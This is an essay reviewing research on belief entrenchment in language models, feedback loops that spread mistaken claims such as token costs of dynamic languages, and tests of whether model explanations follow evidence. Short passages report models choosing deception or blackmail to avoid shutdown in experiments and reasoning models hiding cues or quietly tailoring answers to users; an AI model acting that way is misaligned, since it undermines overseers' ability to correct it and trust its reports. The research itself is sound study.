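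Slocum and colleagues provide a clearer case because they knew the initial beliefs were false. Their Qwen3-32B model changed its position during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases, despite being prompted to look for contradictions. Letting it reason for up to 1,200 tokens made almost no difference. In one answer, the model wrote that 350°F is the common advice for cakes but still chose 450°F. Slocum and colleagues suspect that current training gives models little incentive to question their firm beliefs.

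Extra reasoning helps in some settings. *DERELAB* (2026) tests conclusions that are reasonable until new information weakens them, and found a significant bias towards the existing conclusion in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. Several models correctly identified a new fact as weakening a conclusion but, in the same turn, answered that the conclusion still followed. In Qwen3-32B, however, extended reasoning suppressed the bias. If each sentence only made the model more likely to keep its first answer, more reasoning should have increased the bias.

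The two results may differ because the beliefs came from different sources. *DERELAB* tests conclusions from the prompt, which a model can check by rereading. Slocum and colleagues had trained the false belief into the model, so anything the model recalled while reasoning was likely to agree with that belief.

### The martingale test

It is hard to tell from a single answer whether a model has grown more confident for good reasons, but researchers can test statistically for a pattern across many answers.

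If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance but expects an hour's thought to raise this to 80%, the estimate should already be 80%. A rational reasoner can expect to change its mind, but it can't predict in which direction. Over many questions, its high estimates should therefore not tend to rise, nor its low ones to fall. A sequence of estimates with this property is called a martingale.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a regression:

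change in belief = M × starting belief + constant + error

The score is the slope M, which should be zero for a rational reasoner. A positive score means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean, which is entrenchment. For example, if M is 0.1 and the constant is −0.05, an 80% belief rises to 83% on average and a 20% belief falls to 17%. A negative score means that strong beliefs tend to move back towards the middle.

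He et al. tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on forecasting events, considering opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and deciding whether a conference should accept a research paper. Another model read the reasoning and estimated how strongly each step supported the answer. Its estimates agreed fairly well with those of two human raters.

When models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject had positive scores. The averages were 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. These are changes per step, so they can add up over a long answer. Telling the models to think critically barely lowered the average score, from 0.075 to 0.072. In forecasting, predictions tended to be less accurate when scores were further from zero.

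Some of this apparent entrenchment may come from writing style. Writers often start cautiously and end with a firm conclusion, and models have learned to do the same. Since the scores come from the text, an answer that moves from "probably" to "therefore" could look entrenched even if the model's probability never changed. Oddly, the three negative scores all came from prompts that told the models to stick to their first view, which should have produced the most entrenchment, and when two copies of a model debated a forecast, none of the 18 scores was clearly different from zero.

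Random errors in measuring the beliefs are unlikely to explain the entrenchment, however. If the judge rates a starting belief too high, its next rating will probably be lower, and the belief will seem to have drifted back. Such errors push the score down, so they would tend to hide entrenchment rather than create it. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* checked this with a simulated reasoner that followed Bayes' rule exactly. With noisy measurements, the ordinary regression gave it a score of −0.035. A corrected version, which also uses the belief from one step earlier, gave almost exactly zero.

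The same study applied the corrected test to five models from late 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as they chose batches of chemistry and biology experiments and saw the results. The scores were negative, meaning the models overreacted to new data, whether the prompt used real chemical names, generic labels or unrelated words such as car makes and birds.

The two findings are compatible. He and colleagues studied models that kept reasoning without new evidence, whereas the models in the biochemical study kept receiving it. Together, the findings suggest that models become overconfident as they reason but can still change their minds, even too readily, when new results come in.

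An average can hide particular beliefs that don't change, though. In one of the chemistry datasets, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the best ligand (a molecule that attaches to the metal in a catalyst), with or without reasoning and tools. If an agent never tries an option, it won't see the result that could correct its belief. Similarly, a coding agent that blames functional style for a slow program might rewrite the program in an imperative style without trying a different library.

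Commitment fits the programmer's chat well because the model receives the table once and then writes its whole explanation without seeing anything new. Commitment is a weaker explanation for an agent that reruns the programs and gets new results as it works. It also doesn't explain why the model names the paradigm in the first place.

Researchers could test how much the text a model has already written affects the rest of its answer. They could stop an answer just after it blames the paradigm, change the cause to the library, and let the model continue. If the model went on to defend the library just as confidently, much of that defense would come from the text already written. If it returned to the paradigm, the belief from training would be the stronger influence.

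### Rewards for sounding right

After a model's initial training on text, its developer usually has people or other models compare pairs of its answers, then trains it to give more of the preferred kind. These judges will rarely rerun a benchmark when they compare explanations of it. They may prefer "Functional code allocates more memory", which sounds expert, to "these numbers don't show the cause", which can sound like a failure to answer. If they do so often enough, the model will learn to name a cause whether or not the data support one.

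The wording of a user's question can also reinforce the belief. A user who asks "Why is functional code so slow here?" assumes that the functional style causes the slowness, and a model trained to be agreeable may accept that assumption.

The evidence for this mechanism is mostly indirect. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) reviews research in which models trained on human feedback often agreed with users' false beliefs. It also reports that models acting as judges tend to favour answers that are longer, more confident or more like their own. This matters because developers use such judges in training as well as testing. Wu and colleagues cite a similar finding, that training models to be warm made them less accurate.

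These findings concern agreement and tone. They do not show that rewards cause false attributions, and some evidence points the other way. Assistants like the five that Brown and Cusati questioned have usually had this kind of training, yet none of the five took a clear position on static typing and bugs. They might have been less cautious if asked about a particular table.

The simplest check would be to give the same tables to a model before and after this stage of training. If it gave unsupported explanations as often and as firmly before this stage, the rewards would not be the cause. The earlier version might need a few worked examples to answer in the right format, and those would have to include some where the correct answer is that the data are inconclusive.

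Even if rewards matter, they explain why a model states a false cause confidently better than they explain why it picks that cause. A judge who likes confident answers should rate a confident answer about memory caches or a slow library just as highly. The model's tendency to name the paradigm as the cause would still need another explanation, most likely how often programmers have written about it.

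## Can a mistaken claim feed on itself through the web and later models?

Models pick up claims that appear often in their training text, and they now write some of that text themselves. A mistaken claim could therefore gain support without anyone finding new evidence for it. The loop would have four steps:

1. People publish the claim.
2. A model repeats it, either because it learned the claim in training or because a search found it.
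3. People publish new text or code that came from the model or relies on its answers.
4. A search engine retrieves the new material, or a developer trains the next model on it.

One claim about programming languages has visibly gone through the first two steps.

### From a token count to a general rule

Companies usually charge for language models by the token, so programmers want to know which languages use the fewest. By January 2026, a blogger had compared 19 popular languages using Rosetta Code, a site that collects solutions to the same small tasks in many languages. *Which programming languages are most token-efficient?* (2026), a note recommending the post, repeats its main finding that C needed the most tokens, 2.6 times as many as Clojure, which needed the fewest. Dynamic languages mostly needed relatively few tokens, which the blogger attributed to programmers not having to declare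 types.

The blogger warned that the comparison had many possible biases and wasn't a scientific study. Haskell and F# were also exceptions. They are statically typed, but their programs were nearly as short as those in the best dynamic languages because their compilers can infer most types. The programs were also tiny, with the average Clojure solution having 109 tokens, about as many as a paragraph of English.

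Other people passed the figures on, and one used them to argue for Ruby. In August 2026, a software engineer searched Google for "dynamic vs static language token cost". The AI summary began with the claim that dynamically typed languages generally have a lower token cost because they lack type declarations, and it cited the post. This general rule about what it costs to use a model was based on a count of the tokens in some very short programs.

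But a coding agent also uses tokens to reason and to fix its mistakes. A language with short programs can still require many tokens if the agent keeps making mistakes in it.

### What larger tasks showed

The engineer doubted the rule and tested it with GPT-5.6 Sol on two much larger tasks. In the first, agents received the specification of zstd, a data compression format, and had to write a complete decoder. They had no internet access and couldn't see the tests. The engineer compared cost and correctness across languages at the medium and "ultra" effort settings.

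At medium effort the rule seemed to hold. If we leave out the obscure languages, the dynamic ones were mostly cheaper and more often correct. Someone who stopped there could have published a confirmation. At ultra effort the results were mixed, with more static languages than dynamic ones among the best.

The second task was to recreate Pandoc, a program that converts documents from one format to another. Agents could see one set of tests, and the engineer scored them on another. Neither typing nor brevity was strongly related to cost or success. J, a very terse language that had averaged 70 tokens on the Rosetta tasks, showed no such advantage on the larger tasks. Popular languages tended to do somewhat better on both tasks.

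Some scores depended on a single quirk. In Clojure, 36 of 40 decoders written at medium effort failed tests because of a conversion that rejects byte values above 127. At ultra effort, only 5 of 40 failed for this reason. The conversion has little to do with dynamic typing or functional programming, though it would be easy to blame either for Clojure's poor result.

If the tests were sound, the two tasks refute the claim that dynamic languages are always cheaper. They don't show that static languages are cheaper, or that the claim is wrong for most tasks. The engineer makes much the same point and warns against drawing conclusions about any single language. Coding agents set up the tests. The engineer probably had more than 100 faults fixed, counting each language and setting separately, and expects that others remain. The code isn't public. A third task, implementing a complicated board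 game, couldn't be used to compare the languages because agents scored about zero in all of them.

Before looking at the results, the engineer wrote down that they were 95% confident the rule would fail. This was good practice, but a tester who expects a certain result may still look harder for faults when they don't get it.

*The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* gives the rule more support. After adjusting for the difficulty of each problem, it found that models used 1.28 to 1.69 times as many tokens with OCaml as with Python, depending on the model. The results for Java were less consistent. GLM-5.2 used about a third more tokens with Java than with Python, while Gemma 4 used about 15% fewer, though the Gemma 4 result could be due to chance.

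Python was the only dynamic language in the study and is probably also the one models have seen most, so the study can't separate the effect of typing from that of familiarity. It is evidence against the explanation in Google's summary, though, because OCaml, like Haskell, needs few type declarations. The extra cost came at least partly from extra work. Qwen3.6 typically needed six turns to write its first correct OCaml program and one to write its first correct Python program. Agents also kept working after they had succeeded. Gemma typically wrote about 2,000 tokens to get a correct Rust program and then another 7,300.

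### Errors in search results and errors in models

Google's summary cited the post, so the claim evidently reached it through search. Such an error can disappear quickly if the blogger rewrites the post or the search engine starts to favour a rebuttal. An error that a model learned in training stays until someone retrains it, and it comes with no link for the reader to check.

It isn't always obvious whether an error reached a model's answer through training or through search. In early 2024, researchers in Sweden published two blog posts and two fake papers about "bixonimania", an eye condition they had invented. One of the papers stated that it was made up. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that by April Microsoft's Copilot was calling it an intriguing and relatively rare condition, and that Gemini and ChatGPT also treated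 it as real. The researchers wanted to show how training data shapes models, but a few months is a short time for new text to get into a trained model, so search is at least as likely an explanation for those first answers.

Some scientists later cited the fake papers in their own work, which put the false claim into new publications. These citations don't show that a chatbot helped the claim get there, because the scientists may have found the papers without one.

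The nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is better evidence of an error passing through training. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to a scanning error that joined words from neighbouring columns in two papers from the 1950s. The phrase later appeared in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot. When the researchers gave models snippets of the original papers to continue, GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

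By April 2025 the phrase was in 22 papers. Its use had grown in the 2020s, as we would expect if authors were getting it from models, but Snoswell and colleagues don't show which authors used a model. Their evidence that the error passed from text into models is much stronger than their evidence that it then passed from models into papers.

### Is published code becoming more like models' code?

The third step is easier to study in code than in prose, because programmers publish so much code and its style is easy to measure. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined 22,074 GitHub repositories linked to research papers in *code_transformed*. Models tend to write longer names than people do and to favour snake_case (words joined by underscores, as in max_length). In the Python repositories, the share of function names in snake_case rose from 40.7% in early 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter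 of 2025.

Xu and colleagues suggest that models may be influencing human programmers to write code the way models do. The rise is consistent with that, but some of these trends began before people widely used such models, and the study didn't measure how much of the code models had written. Programmers may have kept their old habits while publishing more code written by models. The difference hardly matters for the loop, since the next model would train on the same files either way.

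The drift also depends on how people use the models. When a model revised a person's solution, its Python code stayed fairly close to the original, with similarity scores of 0.50 to 0.85 on a scale where 1 means the same mix of words. When it wrote from scratch, its similarity to the person's code was only 0.21 to 0.27.

*Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (Tamura and Tsugawa, 2026) compared new repositories in six languages whose change logs mentioned a tool such as Claude or Copilot with repositories whose logs didn't. The repositories that mentioned AI tools followed each language's existing majority style more closely, so models don't seem to push all the languages towards one style. In Rust, the usual snake_case made up 77.9% of function names in repositories that mentioned AI tools and 66.0% in the others. In Java, the usual camelCase, as in maxLength, made up 85.6%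 and 77.8% respectively.

Names have also become less varied. The average difference in naming style among Python repositories was about 20% smaller for those created in the third quarter of 2025 than for those created in early 2023. But we can't conclude from the study that models caused this. Claude may appear in a log because the program uses Claude, and many people use such tools without mentioning them. Local habits persisted too. In five of the six languages, programmers who were closer in the network of collaborators still chose more similar names.

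Both studies measured habits, such as a preference for underscores, rather than mistaken beliefs. They make it plausible that models strengthen a view that is already common, but neither tested whether this happens with claims about speed or bugs.

### Help for languages that are already popular

Models could also strengthen existing patterns by being more useful in some languages than in others. In *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five models 3,011 LeetCode problems to solve in nine languages. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, solved 79.8% of them in Python, 24.3% in Erlang and 20.8% in Racket.

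The pattern was similar when AI tools built 17 applications using six combinations of web software. Applications built with the popular combinations often worked within three attempts, while many built with the less common ones took more than five or never worked.

Gu and colleagues infer a loop in which programmers choose the languages that models handle well and publish more code in them, which gives later models more of that code to train on. Models' tendency to default to Python would strengthen the loop. The inference is reasonable, but the experiments measured only how well models performed at one time. They didn't track which languages programmers chose or show that a language lost users because models were bad at it.

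The performance gap may also be shrinking. In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, newer models that could run their tests were about as accurate in OCaml, Rust and Java as in Python, except that Gemma did poorly in OCaml. The remaining disadvantage was mostly cost. However, none of those languages is as rare as Erlang.

Erlang and Racket are both functional languages, so a reader could easily conclude from these scores that models are bad at functional programming. If enough people believed this and avoided functional languages, later models would have less functional code to learn from, and the claim could become more accurate. The cause would still be scarce training data rather than the functional style.

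### Claims that make themselves true

The best experiment on self-fulfilling claims tests claims about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied what the training text said about AI. They then asked the models to choose between two actions in situations where an AI could either act as its developers intended or do something else, such as deceive them to avoid being shut down.

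A model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45% of the time. When about 1% of the training text consisted of added stories, articles and other documents about AIs behaving badly, the rate rose to 51%. When the added documents described AIs behaving well, it fell to 9%. Other language models had written all of the added documents, so the experiment shows that text from some models can change how a later one behaves.

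The effect was much stronger for good behaviour than for bad. On questions that none of the added documents were based on, the documents about bad behaviour left the rate at 40%, while those about good behaviour cut it to 6%. After further training to make the models helpful and safe, the model trained on the extra bad examples behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text lowered the original rate from 45% to 31%, which suggests that existing writing about AI has some influence.

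According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), Anthropic traced Claude's blackmail to such writing, specifically science fiction in its training text. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) recall in *Teaching Claude Why* that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, calls the general idea "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. The experiment by Tice and colleagues partly addresses his doubt, but its models were small and its documents were far more concentrated than those repeating a web claim about Haskell are likely to be.

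### How a majority could grow

A small calculation shows what the loop would need in order to strengthen a claim. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Let p be the share of current texts on a subject that make the claim. In each round, new texts replace the old ones. Models write a share a of them, and people write the rest without being influenced by models. A share h of the people's texts make the claim. If f(p) is the share of the models' texts that make it, then the new share is

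p′ = (1 − a)h + a × f(p).

Suppose models exaggerate whichever view is more common, according to the rule

f(p) = p³ / (p³ + (1 − p)³).

When 60% of the texts make the claim, models make it 0.216 / (0.216 + 0.064), or 77%, of the time. If models write half of the new texts and people keep making the claim 60% of the time, the next share is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.77, or about 0.69. The table continues the calculation and compares the results with those for a model that copies the balance of its training text, where f(p) = p.

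| Round | Models exaggerate the majority | Models copy the balance |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Eventually | 0.79 | 0.60 |

Copying alone therefore doesn't strengthen the claim. If something temporarily pushed the share to 80%, it would drift back to 60% under copying alone, because people keep adding their own texts. The growth comes from the exaggeration, which is separate from a model becoming more confident while it writes a single answer.

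Some exaggeration is plausible, since a model that always gave its most likely answer would turn a 60–40 split into 100–0. But the rule here may be too strong. It would raise the percentage of Rust function names in snake_case from 66% to 88%, whereas the repositories that mentioned AI tools had 77.9%. This comparison is rough because people wrote some of the code in both groups. The result also depends on how many of the new texts models write. If they wrote only a fifth, the share would settle at about 0.65.

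The equation does not depend on whether the claim is true. A correct claim held by 60% of people would grow in the same way, and one held by 40% would shrink to about 21% of the texts.

### What could break the loop

Developers also train models by running the programs the models write and rewarding those that pass tests. If false claims in the training text lead a model to write invalid Rust, its programs won't compile and so won't be rewarded. This is a strong check on code but a weak one on explanations. A model could learn to write fast functional programs and still say that functional code is slow, because the tests don't score that claim. To correct the explanation, a developer would have to reward something that depends on it, such as predicting how an edit will change the running time.

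New measurements can also help, and models have made them cheaper. The engineer who tested the token rule put the cost of having a model write one zstd decoder at about $20, far less than hiring a programmer. But a careful comparison needs many such runs and a lot of checking, so it still takes much more money and work than repeating someone else's figure.

Corrections reach search-based answers fastest. They can also influence a model that learned the error in training. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to hold a false belief about baking cakes, and a web search weakened that belief. But corrections are often uneven. Some journals retracted papers containing "vegetative electron microscopy" while others defended them, and the publisher Elsevier tried to justify the phrase before correcting it. Removing every text with the phrase from the training data would also remove the articles explaining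 that it is nonsense.

In the illustrative model, a correction can arrive too late. Suppose the overall share of texts making the claim has settled at 79%, and a rebuttal then lowers the share among people's texts from 60% to 45%. The overall share falls only to about 67%, because models keep repeating the old majority claim. If both shares had started at 45%, the overall share would have fallen to about 24%. If the rebuttal instead lowers the share among people's texts to 40%, the claim eventually collapses, but the overall share takes 11 rounds to fall below half.

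### Has the whole loop happened for a claim about paradigms?

Nobody has shown that this happens. The token claim spread from a blog post to other posts and then to Google's summary, but there is no record of anyone publishing the claim because of the summary, or of a later model learning it from what they published.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) studies the whole loop more generally, using simulations and data on how people use GPT models. It proposes that people and models will eventually converge on false beliefs by learning from each other, and it presents its usage data as the first real-world evidence of a loop that reinforces users' beliefs. These results support the mechanism but don't show a particular false claim about programming completing the loop.

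The token claim would be a good one to track because the 2.6-fold gap between C and Clojure is distinctive and the post's approximate date is known. A model whose training text ends in 2025 shouldn't be able to produce the figure without search unless the figure was already in circulation. If later models can do so, the claim has probably entered their training text. It would be harder to find pages whose writers got the figure from a model, and then to show that training a later model without those pages makes its statements of the rule less firm.

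## Does the explanation change when the data change?

Swapping the scores in a benchmark table can show how much a model's explanation depends on them. Suppose a table pairs functional languages with other languages, and the functional ones lead. The researcher asks a model many times what caused the difference, then swaps the two scores in each pair, leaves every other word alone and asks again. The *evidence sensitivity* of the explanation is

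share of answers crediting functional design when functional languages lead − share crediting it when the scores are swapped.

In an invented example, 80% of one model's answers to the original table cite functional design as the reason for the result, as do 70% of its answers to the swapped table. Its sensitivity is 0.10, and most of its answers to the swapped table explain a lead that the functional languages don't have there. For another model, the share falls from 80% with the original table to 5% with the swapped one, so its sensitivity is 0.75.

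### What swapping the scores can miss

Researchers should report the rate for each table as well as the difference between them. A model that credits functional design 5% of the time with either table has a sensitivity of zero, but it isn't favoring functional design regardless of the data, because it rarely gives that explanation.

A high sensitivity can also mislead. A model might credit functional design for a lead and blame it for a deficit, which would give a high score even though the model names the paradigm every time. Separately counting the explanations that blame the paradigm would reveal this. A model might also give one stock explanation for a lead and another for a deficit, so that its explanation depends only on which language won.

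The test should also use invented scores, because a model may have seen AutoCodeBench's results in training, and its memory of them could interfere with how it explains the swapped numbers.

Some models follow swapped evidence too readily. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), models decided whether to approve requests after seeing three past cases. Changing only the recorded outcomes of those cases from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate by 39.1 percentage points. DeepSeek followed the outcomes whether or not they were right. On requests that people had also judged, its agreement with the human answer rose by 20.5 points when the recorded outcomes matched that answer and fell by 18.6 points when they contradicted it.

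A swap can also just confuse a model. *The CRISTAL Method* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4o learned from examples to sort business assets into "high growth" and "time-bomb". When the researchers swapped the two labels, its accuracy fell to about 40%, no better than chance. If GPT-4o had kept the labels' usual meanings, it would have been consistently wrong. Its prior seems to have kept it from learning the new pattern, but without fully determining its answers.

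### Hiding the names

A swapped table still contains the names "Haskell" and "Java", and a model may associate both with claims it learned in training. Researchers can replace them with "Language A" and "Language B" to see how much the names affect the explanation.

A model can't attribute a result to functional design if nothing in its input identifies which language is functional, so a better comparison keeps a column for paradigm and changes only its labels. One version uses "functional" and "imperative", and the other uses "type 1" and "type 2". If the model attributes the gap to this column much more often in the first version than in the second, the difference comes from what it learned about functional programming in training.

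*Epistemic Blinding* (Cuccarese, 2026) applied name-masking to cancer genes. Claude received measurements for 100 genes and had to pick the 20 best drug targets from the data alone. For colorectal cancer, it ranked the gene KRAS first and cited its "proven therapeutic tractability", which was not in the data. When the same gene was labelled Gene_088, Claude ranked it fifth. Hiding the names changed 16% of the top 20 across four cancers, and 35% in a similar test on companies in the S&P 500 share index.

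The effect was largest where the measurements gave little reason to prefer one gene over another, as we would expect if the model were filling gaps with what it learned in training. But Cuccarese ran each cancer comparison only once, so some of the 16% may be ordinary variation between runs. The company test used five runs, and the same few companies tended to move in the same direction, which is harder to attribute to chance.

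Names also give models useful information. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) tested how well models predict numbers from a few examples, using R², a score on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. With five examples, real variable names raised every model's median score by 0.25 to 0.51. A model that does worse without names may simply have lost that information.

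Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, interpret such a loss more harshly. They replaced words such as "smoking" and "cancer" with X₁ and X₂ in yes-or-no questions that gave all the necessary probabilities. On questions about the effect of an intervention, the average accuracy of five small models fell from 61.8% to 54.2%. Nine larger models lost about as much. The drop was 21.3 points for questions about vaccines, but there was no drop for some subjects without strong everyday associations.

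Yu and Zhou conclude that the models show little evidence of causal reasoning once placeholders replace the familiar words. Because accuracy didn't fall on questions about simple associations, they argue that the placeholders didn't make questions harder in general. But the small models got only 50.8% of those questions right to begin with, about what guessing would give, so their accuracy had little room to fall. In the main test, the models also had to answer without reasoning in writing.

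Masking names doesn't always stop a model from recognizing the data. Cuccarese notes that a mutation rate of 42% in colorectal cancer is enough to identify KRAS. *HindsightBench* (2026) cites earlier findings that, even after researchers had removed the names, models still benefited from knowing how past events turned out. In a benchmark table, an unusual score or a list of 20 languages in a familiar order could reveal the source. Researchers can check for this by asking the model to guess what the labels stand for.

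### Tables with nothing to explain

Another test gives the model a table in which paradigm makes no difference. The researcher can assign the scores to languages at random and state how many problems each score covers, so that the model has some basis for judging whether a gap is noise. If the model still offers a cause for the higher-scoring group's lead, it attributes causes too readily.

In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tried this with medicine. They wrote 1,000 lists of patients in which the recovery rate was the same with and without a treatment, and asked models to rate the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100. GPT-4o-mini never gave a zero and averaged 76, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 41 and Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 33.

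The models rated invented treatments slightly higher than real ones, so beliefs about particular medicines don't explain these ratings. A no-difference test can therefore show that a model invents effects without showing that its prior about the named cause is responsible. Carro and colleagues also warn that models may avoid the ends of a rating scale. They tested no treatments that worked, so we don't know whether those would have been rated higher.

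These models are old, but newer systems still find effects that aren't there. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) gave research agents financial data and asked whether anything in the data predicted returns. In one set of 80 samples that contained no predictor, the agents reported a predictor in 16% to 42% of cases, depending on the agent. The instructions set no standard of proof, so the agents weren't breaking a rule, but a reader would probably expect fewer false alarms.

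*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models inferred unsupported relationships more often than people did. Most of the models favoured the option that came with more positive statements. A programming language with more entries in a table might look better to a model for the same reason.

Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, compare an agent's answers on real data with its answers on meaningless data. They gave GPT-5.2-Codex 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, and had it answer from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). It analysed each dataset 100 times. It also analysed 100 copies in which the researchers had shuffled every column separately, which destroys any relationship between them. They then measured how much the two sets of answers overlapped:

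overlap = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_shuffled(x)) dx

Here f_real and f_shuffled are the distributions of the answers. Their overlap is 0 if they share no values and 1 if they are identical. The researchers trusted a yes only if the average answer on the real data was reliably above 50 and the overlap was below 0.2.

Five datasets passed. On a question about mortgage lending, the agent averaged 53.5 with an overlap of 0.10. On one about schools, it averaged 55.8, a slightly stronger yes, but the overlap was 0.28, so its answers were too similar to those it gave for noise. On the other five datasets, the agent usually answered no. But every dataset had at least one run that produced a yes, so a user who ran the agent only once could have received that answer.

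A no-difference test can mislead if its question assumes a cause, as "Why did the functional languages do better?" does. A fairer question is "Does this table show that paradigm made a difference?" Comparing the model's answers to both questions would show how much the wording affects them.

### Adding the cause, or asking for a prediction

A researcher can also keep the scores the same and add a fact that should change the explanation. For Elixir and Python, the fact could be that the gap disappeared when both languages were tested on the same problems. A model that still credits functional design for the gap has failed to use decisive evidence.

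If the model changes its explanation, it may only be reacting to the extra sentence, since people usually mention a detail because they think it matters. So the researcher should also try a sentence that sounds technical but can't explain the gap, such as "Both sets of problems ran on the same machine." A model that stops using functional design as the explanation in both cases is responding to any caveat. The sentence that does explain the gap should avoid words like "confounder" or "unfair", which would give away the answer.

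In the last of these tests, the model predicts which languages will score highest, and why, before it receives any scores. This reveals its prior. If it predicts that functional languages will score highest because of immutability, and still cites immutability as an advantage when they score lower than the others, the mistake is easy to see.

But the prediction can affect the later explanation. After a model writes that immutability will help, it may keep arguing for that claim, or it may correct the error and be more careful than usual. To measure the prior without this effect, researchers should ask for the prediction in a separate conversation. Keeping both steps in one conversation instead tests whether predicting first improves the explanation.

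### How many answers, and who reads them

Models give different answers to the same question, so each version of a table needs many. If a researcher collects n answers to each table and finds rates p and q, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity is

(p − q) ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n).

With 100 answers to each table, the invented sensitivity of 0.10 has an interval from −0.02 to 0.22, so the model may not have responded to the swap. Distinguishing 0.10 from zero would take about 150 answers per table. The sensitivity of 0.75 has an interval from 0.66 to 0.84.

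Asking the model how sure it is doesn't replace this work. Rewolinski and colleagues had a second agent read each analysis and estimate how often a repeat would give a more positive answer. The correlation between its estimates and the actual results was only 0.34 on the real data and 0.18 on the shuffled data.

We also learn little about other tables from a hundred answers to one table. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) address this by drawing whole scenarios at random, with repeats allowed, recalculating the result 2,000 times, and taking the middle 95% of those results as the interval. In the study of approval decisions, the effect of the recorded outcomes was positive for all nine policies. If each policy's effect were equally likely to be positive or negative, all nine would have the same sign with probability 2 × (1/2)⁹, or about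 0.4%.

Raters then have to decide whether each answer credits functional design. If they know that the scores were swapped, they may read a vague sentence as the mistake they were expecting, so they shouldn't know which table the model saw. An answer that begins "Elixir's 30-point lead" would reveal this, but the researcher can replace language names, numbers and words such as "lead" with blanks before the raters see the text. The researcher should also decide in advance how to count an answer that lists functional design as one of several possible explanations.

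Language models can do the rating, but the choice of model affects the scores. Gema and colleagues used one judge for their main results, then rescored everything with another. Every model they tested had a higher rate on their main measure under the second judge, but the main comparisons still held. Differences between conditions are therefore safer to report than the rates themselves.

### When doubting the table is reasonable

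The main objection to these tests is that a sensible reader may doubt a surprising table, so low sensitivity could reflect good judgement.

If a researcher states how reliable the data are, Bayes' rule gives how much the model's answer should change. Suppose a model assigns an 80% probability to functional languages having led, which is odds of 4 to 1. The researcher states in the prompt that 90% of the tables in a collection are correct and the other 10% have the two groups' scores reversed, then gives the model a table in which functional languages trail. The odds that they really led should fall to 4 × (10/90), or 0.44, which is a probability of 31%. If only 60% of the tables were correct, the odds should fall to 4 × (40/60), or 2.67, which is a probability of 73%, so the model should still conclude that functional languages probably led, despite the table.

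Once there is a correct answer, too little and too much movement both count as errors. A convenient score divides the change in the logarithm of the model's odds by the change that Bayes' rule requires. For the collection in which 90% of tables are correct, it works out as follows:

| Model's estimate after seeing the table | Score | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.45 | Too little |
| 31% | 1.00 | Correct |
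| 10% | 1.63 | Too much |

This scores a belief about which languages led. To score a belief about the cause, the prompt must also include the probability of the result if functional design were responsible and the probability if it weren't.

Models can update too little or too much when they see new data. The models in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* updated too little. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes a model with a strong prior that updated too much, as its probability estimate dropped to 0.51 after it saw new experimental evidence. Combining the same prior and evidence by Bayes' rule gave 0.74. A test that only checked whether the estimate had changed would have missed this error.

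### Does the model mention what influenced it?

A model may respond to the data properly and still give a false account of how it reached its answer. The usual test for this goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023). As Karvonen and colleagues describe it, the researcher adds a cue to the prompt, such as a suggested answer to a multiple-choice question. If removing the cue changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention the cue.

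By 2025, researchers were applying the test to models that reason at length before answering. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that these models mentioned cues significantly more often than other models. They still left many out, as the low rates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 show. The rate also depends on the kind of cue. *Lie to Me* reports that, on 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones.

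In 2026, Gema and colleagues gave 15 open models a cue that revealed the user's preferences, such as their politics. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, as when an agent looks something up. Some cues stated the preference, while others were raw emails or notes from which the model had to infer it. Among answers that matched the preference, the researchers counted how often the model's reasoning included a decision to suit the user. Every model did this less often when the cue came from a tool, even though the text was identical. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Every model also did this less often when it had to infer the preference.

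The finding matters for coding agents, which usually get benchmark results and project notes through tools. But the rates may make the models look less faithful than they were. Answers matched the planted preference only 43% to 58% of the time, so some of the matching answers would probably have been the same without it. In those cases, the model did not decide to follow the preference and had no such decision to report. If models pay less attention to tool results, more of the matches there could be coincidences, which could explain part of the gap.

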